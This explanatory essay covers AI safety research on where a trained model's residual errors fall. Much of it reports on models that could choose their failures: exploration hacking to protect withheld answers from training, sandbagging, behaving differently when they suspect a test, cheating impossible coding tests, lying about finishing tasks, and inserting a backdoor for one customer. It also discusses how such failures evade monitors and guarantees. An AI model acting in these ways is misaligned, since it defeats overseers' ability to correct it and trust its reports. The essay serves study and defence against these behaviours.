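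They compare two solutions, U, which is simple but misaligned, and V, which is complex but aligned. Let a be the amount by which U's average loss on the data exceeds V's, and let b be the amount by which V is more complex. The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a solution sits in a broader basin of good parameter settings. After n examples, a Bayesian learner's odds between them are roughly

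log(P(U)/P(V)) ≈ b log n − an.

The learner prefers U as long as n/log n is below b/a. If U's extra loss is 0.0001 and V's coefficient is higher by 10, this preference lasts for about 1.4 million examples. If U fails on cases ten times rarer, so that its extra loss is 0.00001, the preference lasts for nearly 17 million. Rare failures are therefore slow to disappear when they come from a simple shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model after training, for instance to run it on a phone, tends to trade accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

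The argument might work better for strategic failure. If a selectively dishonest system needs extra machinery, it is more complex than an honest one, and if the judges mark its failures correctly, its loss is higher too. Both terms then favour honesty at every sample size. This would be the start of an argument for the optimism in the debate safety case.

However, the argument depends on how accurate the judges are. Suppose they reward a false answer on a few questions, so that a system exploiting their mistakes has a loss 0.0001 lower and a coefficient 10 higher than an honest one. The formula favours honesty for the first 1.4 million examples and exploitation after that. More training makes the problem worse because the advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to log n.

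There are also doubts about how well the theory describes real training. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging experiment, in which small transformers learned linear regression from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised, an order consistent with the formula. But the formula assumes a fixed source of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list reinforcement learning, which debate training uses, as a further challenge because the system's own behaviour changes the data.

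In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob likes the theory as a model of Bayesian learning but compares its assumptions to treating a physical system as a harmonic oscillator, an approximation that is accurate in a limit that doesn't always apply. He objects when people take interesting experimental measurements as proof that the theory's expansion around a singularity explains them. Even if it does, the formula only compares solutions that someone has already described, so it doesn't limit where an unknown solution's errors fall.

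### The current research programme

UK AISI has since put the question to outside researchers through the Alignment Project, its £30 million funding programme. *Learning Theory*, a page from the project, asks whether there are ways to restrict what systems can do in the remaining ε error cases. It also asks what can be shown in theory about the largest harm a system's mistakes could cause, given assumptions about an adversary's power. Its examples of mistakes range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommendation of 100 times the correct dose. The team listed this second question among those for which it knew of no prior work. Another question on that list is whether a method like debate could abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee a limited loss of usefulness, which would extend the abstention results to scalable oversight.

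Irving left the institute in 2026 and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from the Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution launched as Sequent and changed its name about two weeks later, after discovering a formal-verification startup with the same name. Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million to it, and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Learning theory is one of Resolution's initial research areas.

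Resolution's founders want to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks directly, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They expect singular learning theory to supply the "knobs", such as when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for, which they hope scalable oversight will supply. They also list low-probability estimation, the attempt to work out how often a model does something too rare for ordinary testing to find.

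A theorem about where errors fall would have to build on a theorem about the total number of errors, and work on that theorem is unfinished. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work, even in a toy model of an AI with superintelligent heuristics. The prover-estimator theorem doesn't contradict him, because it assumes that both debaters have access to the same heuristics. Irving has written that a prover much stronger than the estimator may be able to make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

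## Whether trained models can choose their failures, and how one would know

The theorems on residual error leave open whether a real model could choose its failures. Training pushes a model towards success on the cases it meets, so a model that preferred certain failures would have to protect them from training. It could confine them to cases where the judges mark a wrong answer as right. It could behave well whenever it believed it was in training, and fail only afterwards. Or it could use exploration hacking, never trying the better behaviour, so that training could not reinforce it.

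### How a model could protect a failure

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model has already produced. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 5% of the time. In 10,000 attempts it will give about 500 correct answers, each of which earns a high reward, and training will make such answers more common. If it answers correctly only once in a million attempts, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 attempts will include no correct answers. A model might answer correctly this rarely because the questions are too hard for it, or because it knows the answers and withholds them, as an exploration hacker would.

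*A conceptual framework for exploration hacking* describes what a model would need in order to choose its failures. The model must recognise that it is undergoing reinforcement learning and that the scores on its outputs will shape its future behaviour. It must tend to reason strategically about this and be able to work out which actions to avoid. To place its failures where they do most harm, it would also have to recognise which cases matter.

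To rule this out, Buhl and colleagues require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't missing substantial reward by leaving some strategies untried. The guarantee is also meant to address collusion. Posting as Marie_DB, Buhl explained that a debater that deliberately ignores a flaw in an argument could get more reward by pointing it out, so showing that further exploration would gain the debater little gives some evidence that it isn't holding back. A judge model could collude too, but Buhl thinks it might be incapable of exploration hacking because it needs only human-level ability in a narrow domain.

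UK AISI has only early ideas for obtaining such a guarantee. Several involve estimating how much reward a model would gain by exploring more. Developers could train a second model to predict this gain, or they could have a trusted model attempt each task many times and treat its best answer as the minimum that the model in training should find. They could also freeze one debater, keep training its opponent, and check whether the frozen debater's reward drops. Other ideas involve examining the network's internals, for instance for signs that a little extra training data would have an outsized effect on reward. The team strongly expects to need new techniques of this kind.

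A guarantee that limits only the average reward a model passes up could hold and still allow a small set of chosen failures. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that fails on 100 critical tasks in a million passes up an average of 0.0001 per task. Developers who can detect only shortfalls of 0.001 or more would miss this. They would have to measure reward ten times more finely, or measure it separately on critical tasks. If the judges reward the wrong answer, the model loses no reward by failing, so no amount of exploration would expose the failure.

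### Whether an exploration guarantee is easier than alignment

A commenter under UK AISI's post argued that the plan pushes large parts of the problem into this one requirement. Suppose a model knows a long password that developers could check but never guess. Random exploration would not find the password either, so the training record would look the same whether or not the model knew it. A guarantee that covered this case would have to ensure that the model gives people any knowledge they can verify. The commenter considered this effectively the same as aligning the model to that goal, and thought it contained most of the difficulty of alignment. The commenter did think developers could handle some cases of exploration hacking at some capability levels.

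The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving for as long as training continued. If so, developers would never see a plateau indicating that the model had explored enough.

The team argues that an exploration guarantee is a better-defined target than detecting scheming. If developers mostly trust a reward, they need only show that the model isn't forgoing much of it. They don't have to define scheming or inner alignment, which the team considers fuzzy notions. This is a real advantage for research, but a precisely defined problem can still be very hard, as in the password case.

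The objection is strongest where only the model itself could find the better answer, but many critical failures are probably not like that. If a model ignores a bug in a program, another model may find it, and developers can train the first model on the second one's answer. Stastny and his co-authors describe this kind of training as a central technique for overcoming exploration hacking, but have found that it often substantially reduces the model's performance.

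A model that withholds answers also risks exposure, because people may already have them. In the discussion of Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking*, one participant argued that good countermeasures would force a model to be extremely confident before it avoided any behaviour. Another replied that a 5% chance of exposure might be worth accepting if exploring would force the model to give up its values. The response was that such risks accumulate. If a model withholds 20 behaviours, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure, there is a 64% chance that at least one is exposed. But the risk stays at 5% for a model that needs only one well-placed failure.

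In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, the nonprofit Redwood Research expects that training models to stop underperforming will be easy in some domains, but sees little hope of it in others. It is highly uncertain overall, though it thinks careful countermeasures would lower the risk substantially.

### What experiments have found

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can be detected. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team could not reliably identify those models, even with access to the models' internal activity. Training worked better, and after a single correct demonstration of the task, the underperforming models consistently showed their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement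 did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The success of training suggests that developers may be able to remove hidden failures. However, the red team had created the underperformance by fine-tuning, and Stastny and his co-authors warn that models built to misbehave for research are often fragile. A failure that a model had chosen itself and was trying to keep might persist after a single demonstration. Developers would also have to think of demonstrating the right task.

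Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* identifies the assumptions behind such tests. Fine-tuning a model shows what it can do only if the model does not exploration hack. Simply observing its behaviour is probably informative only if the model is not aware enough of its situation to game the test.

Models often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

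There is also evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training cases, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that someone might be testing it, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

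This matters for error placement because some failures depended on whether the model thought it was being tested. The 0.4% is an average over cases where the model suspected a test and cases where it didn't, so the rate in real use could be higher. None of these experiments demonstrated a model that picks out high-stakes cases and preserves its failures on them through continued training, which would go far beyond this result.

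### Errors that gather without a strategy

Errors can fall in harmful places even if no system puts them there. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that safety assessments could be misleading in this way. The paper examines a plan that starts with AI agents that are not scheming. Each generation helps researchers estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, and developers deploy the next one if the estimate is low enough.

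The estimate depends on tasks with no clear standard of correctness, where human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a more advanced system.

Suppose an agent learns from human approval, and 2% of its papers contain an error that reviewers can spot while another 1% contain an error they can't. Training that removed all the visible errors would cut the measured error rate from 2% to zero and the true rate from 3% to 1%. The remaining errors would all be ones that reviewers can't spot, and some might not resemble human mistakes. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested through the name of a test file, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.

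Current models already fail much more often on some kinds of task than on others. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples, according to developers' figures that the paper cites. A model could fail this often on a rare type of task and still have a low average failure rate over ordinary work.

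The overall assessment could also be wrong even if no paper behind it is in error, judged by its stated uncertainty. Ten papers might each provide sound evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten stop supporting the conclusion at once, and researchers who had treated them as independent would be far too confident.

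A bound on the average error rate only weakly supports a conclusion drawn from many answers. If agents produce 10,000 outputs and the tolerated error rate is 0.001, ten may be wrong, and the final safety assessment may be one of them. That assessment is among the hardest outputs to check, so training is less likely to have corrected errors in it than in ordinary code.

Human research has similar weaknesses, and science has usually recovered from them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that we can't rely on such correction in alignment research, because a misaligned system could do catastrophic damage before anyone discovered the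 mistake.

The claim that AI research would be worse than human research in this respect is plausible but rests more on argument than on direct comparison. The paper proposes an experiment in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. Recording the severity of the errors the second team missed would also test the hope that undetected errors are mostly mild.

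### Measuring rare failures

If a system passes n random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A system with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1−p)^n, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Passing all of 3,000 tests therefore supports an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate.

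An error rate measured on random tests doesn't show where the remaining errors fall. If a system fails on exactly 100 critical tasks in a million, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests include none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests, or about three billion if the failure occurs once in a billion cases. These figures assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

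Where failures are too rare for such tests, developers could turn to low-probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from a model, a precisely specified distribution of inputs and some property of the output. They compare two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects the estimate for this.
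- Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values, and extends it to extreme values that none of those inputs reached.

Wu and Hilton tested both methods on small language models with at most four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular word fragment as its next output. They used about four billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not produce the event even once. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

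A capable system could make importance sampling much harder by failing only on inputs that are difficult to find. Activation extrapolation does not need to find those inputs, but its estimates were less accurate, and a model's activity on ordinary inputs may reveal little about what it would do on them. Both methods also require a definition of failure that a program can check, which is easy to write when the failure is producing a particular word fragment and hard to write when it is sabotage. If such methods worked on large models, though, they might show that the total failure rate was far below the share of critical cases. The system could then fail on at most a small fraction of those cases, even if it placed all its errors there.

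In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving and colleagues (2025) consider a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense knows of a related context in which it would behave badly. They propose looking for methods that produce that second context. For instance, a coding agent might write safe code for most projects but insert a backdoor for one customer, and a successful method would generate a request from that customer. The paper describes the problem and possible research directions, but nobody has a general method that works on very capable models.

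In the safety case, UK AISI suggests using such a method to detect exploration hacking and possibly to prevent it during training. Developers might also use it to generate training data that closely resembles deployment. Finding even one bad context would show developers both a chosen failure and what triggers it, which they could not learn from an error rate. A search that found nothing would be reassuring only if developers had reason to think it was thorough.

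### How long low-stakes settings last

Until such methods exist, developers have to ensure that a few failures would be tolerable, which becomes harder as systems become more capable. UK AISI acknowledges that online training might improve a system's capabilities during deployment and give it access to more harmful actions (D4.1). Sabotage would then require fewer bad actions, so the worst-case risk would rise even if the error rate stayed the same.

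The commenter who expected the systems to subvert the set-up also doubted that developers would have long to use it. They tend to assume there isn't much of a "stable, usable window" between AI competent enough to really help and AI that is radically superhuman, whereas the safety case explicitly assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman. The commenter also had kinds of AI other than large language models in mind, and thought both differences might explain part of the disagreement.

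Buhl, replying as Marie_DB, expected such a window to exist and control measures to contain the systems in the meantime, but neither of them estimated how long the window would last.

The team hopes that early systems, under sufficiently careful conditions, could do essential alignment research before high-stakes systems arrive, so it doesn't need low-stakes settings to last indefinitely. But undetected errors in alignment research could do the most harm. A run in an isolated datacentre may be low-stakes in itself and still produce a paper that leads developers to deploy a dangerous system.

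Another commenter urged the team to decide in advance which questions to ask. A system good enough for alignment research will also be available for work on AI capabilities. The commenter expected that someone would soon use it to start a process of AI improving itself, so the time for asking those questions would start running out immediately.

Competition could shorten it further. In the same discussion, a member of the team compared the limits of human understanding to those of Newtonian physics, which people could use within the range they had tested before they had relativity. AI systems might have a better theory that people could not check, and a safe protocol would then require declining any question beyond the tested range. The team member called this a capability cap and thought it might be acceptable unless success depended on the better theory, for instance in an adversarial competition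 between AI systems. A developer in such a competition would have a strong incentive to remove the cap.
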